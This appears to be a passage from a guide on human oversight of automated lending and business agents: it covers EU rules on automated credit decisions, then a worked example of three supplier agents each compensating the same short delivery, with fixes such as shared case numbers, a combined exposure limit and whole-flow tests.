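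A lender can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The reviewer therefore needs the time and authority to change the outcome.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the redesign. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks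 on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Lenders have to follow the existing article until the institutions adopt a change.

The consumer credit directive applies whenever the assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by software. Under the directive, such a borrower has a right to human intervention by the lender, according to the European Parliament's summary. The Library of Congress (2023) adds that lenders must tell consumers when a personalised offer comes from automated processing, and may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. An agent therefore can't approve a loan that fails this test, however profitable it looks. Member states must apply the rules from 20 November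 2026, according to the legal news blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023), though the details depend on each country's own law.

Staffing plans have to account for the right to human intervention. If a lender's agent refuses 2,000 applications a month, one in ten refused applicants asks for a person, and a proper review takes half an hour, the lender needs 100 hours of reviewers' time each month.

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Their providers and users will have duties on risk management, record keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law moved the start to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. The delay doesn't affect the other two laws,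 so it doesn't give lenders 16 more months without human review.

Rights also depend on the type of borrower. A café owner who trades as an individual has rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects people's data in business as well as in private life, but has no rights under the consumer credit directive when borrowing for the café. A café that is a limited company has no rights under either law.

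### One short delivery in three departments

A company can have good controls in each department and still lose money on problems that involve several of them. For example, the café in the first section paid for twelve boxes of cups at $60 each but received only nine. In this version, the driver records the delivery correctly, and each of the supplier's three agents receives information about the shortage from a different source.

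| Time | Agent and evidence | Action | The agent's own limit | Compensation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Service: the owner's complaint | Refunds $180 | $500 per refund | $180 |
| 11:30 | Finance: a delivery note for nine boxes and an invoice for twelve | Issues a $180 credit note | The invoice total, $720 | $360 |
| 14:00 | Supply chain: three boxes left in the warehouse | Sends the three boxes | Ten boxes per shipment | $540 |

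Each agent has the facts right and handles an amount far below its limit, so neither a confidence threshold nor an amount limit stops any of the three actions. Yet the café has received $540 for a $180 shortage, which no manager would have approved as a single request.

The refund and the credit note needn't have conflicted. In ordinary accounting, the credit note records that the supplier owes the café $180, and the refund settles that debt. The café gets paid twice only if nobody links the two, because it can then keep the refund and still deduct the credit from the supplier's next invoice.

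The mistake would not show up in any one department's figures, because the service team closed a complaint within minutes, the finance team cleared an exception, and the warehouse completed an order. Somebody has to add up the cost of each shortage across all three departments to see the loss.

The three agents should use one case number for the same problem. If each department opens its own case, a search for the customer's complaint won't find the finance exception. The supplier should tie the case to the order line and link the invoice, delivery note and complaint to that case. The payment and shipping systems can then refuse any compensation that has no case number. The link has to be specific enough to tell two problems apart, because one of the nine boxes might also be crushed, and the owner is entitled to compensation for that too.

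**A combined exposure limit.** Exposure is the amount a company stands to lose. The cumulative limit on all compensation for one shortage, mentioned earlier, can be written as:

refunds + credits not yet paid out + replacement goods ≤ value of the shortage

Replacement boxes count at the $60 the café paid, since that is what the supplier owes. The refund request reserves the whole $180, so the credit note can only record that refund, and the decision about the shipment goes to a person. If the supplier wants to add something for goodwill, it can raise the limit by $20, and everyone will know how much is left.

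The same gap exists when customers buy on credit. Suppose a finance agent lets a restaurant chain owe up to $5,000, and the chain already owes $4,500. A supply chain agent may send urgent orders of up to $2,000 before finance invoices them, and it sends one for $1,900. The chain now effectively owes $6,400, although both agents kept to their limits. The supplier needs one limit that includes both unpaid invoices and goods already on their way.

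One named person should own the case and have the authority to decide for all three departments, including the power to cancel a credit note or stop a shipment. A shared limit stops the second payment but doesn't choose the best remedy. Here, the first agent to act chose a refund, but if the café is catering a wedding on Saturday, its owner would rather have had the cups. A department's shared inbox is a poor substitute for a named person, since everyone who reads it can assume a colleague will answer.

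The owner doesn't have to review every shortage. For routine ones, a service manager can be the owner of record and let the agent offer the customer either money or the missing boxes. The manager steps in when a second department wants to act, the customer objects, or the remedy is late. Someone above the three departments should set the combined limit.

**Tests of the whole flow.** The supplier should simulate a short delivery in a full copy of its systems, because testing the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong here. Citigroup's separate tests of its trading systems had the same limitation. The complaint, the delivery note and the stock count can arrive in six different orders, so there are six basic tests. A seventh test should deliver all three at once, to check that two agents can't reserve the same $180. An eighth should take the finance system offline for an hour, to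 see what the other agents do when they can't read the running total.

In every test, the café should receive exactly one remedy. Receiving none is as much a failure as receiving several. The new controls make it more likely that the café gets no refund, credit or cups, because each agent can see that a case is open and may leave it to the others. A deadline after which the case goes to its owner prevents this.
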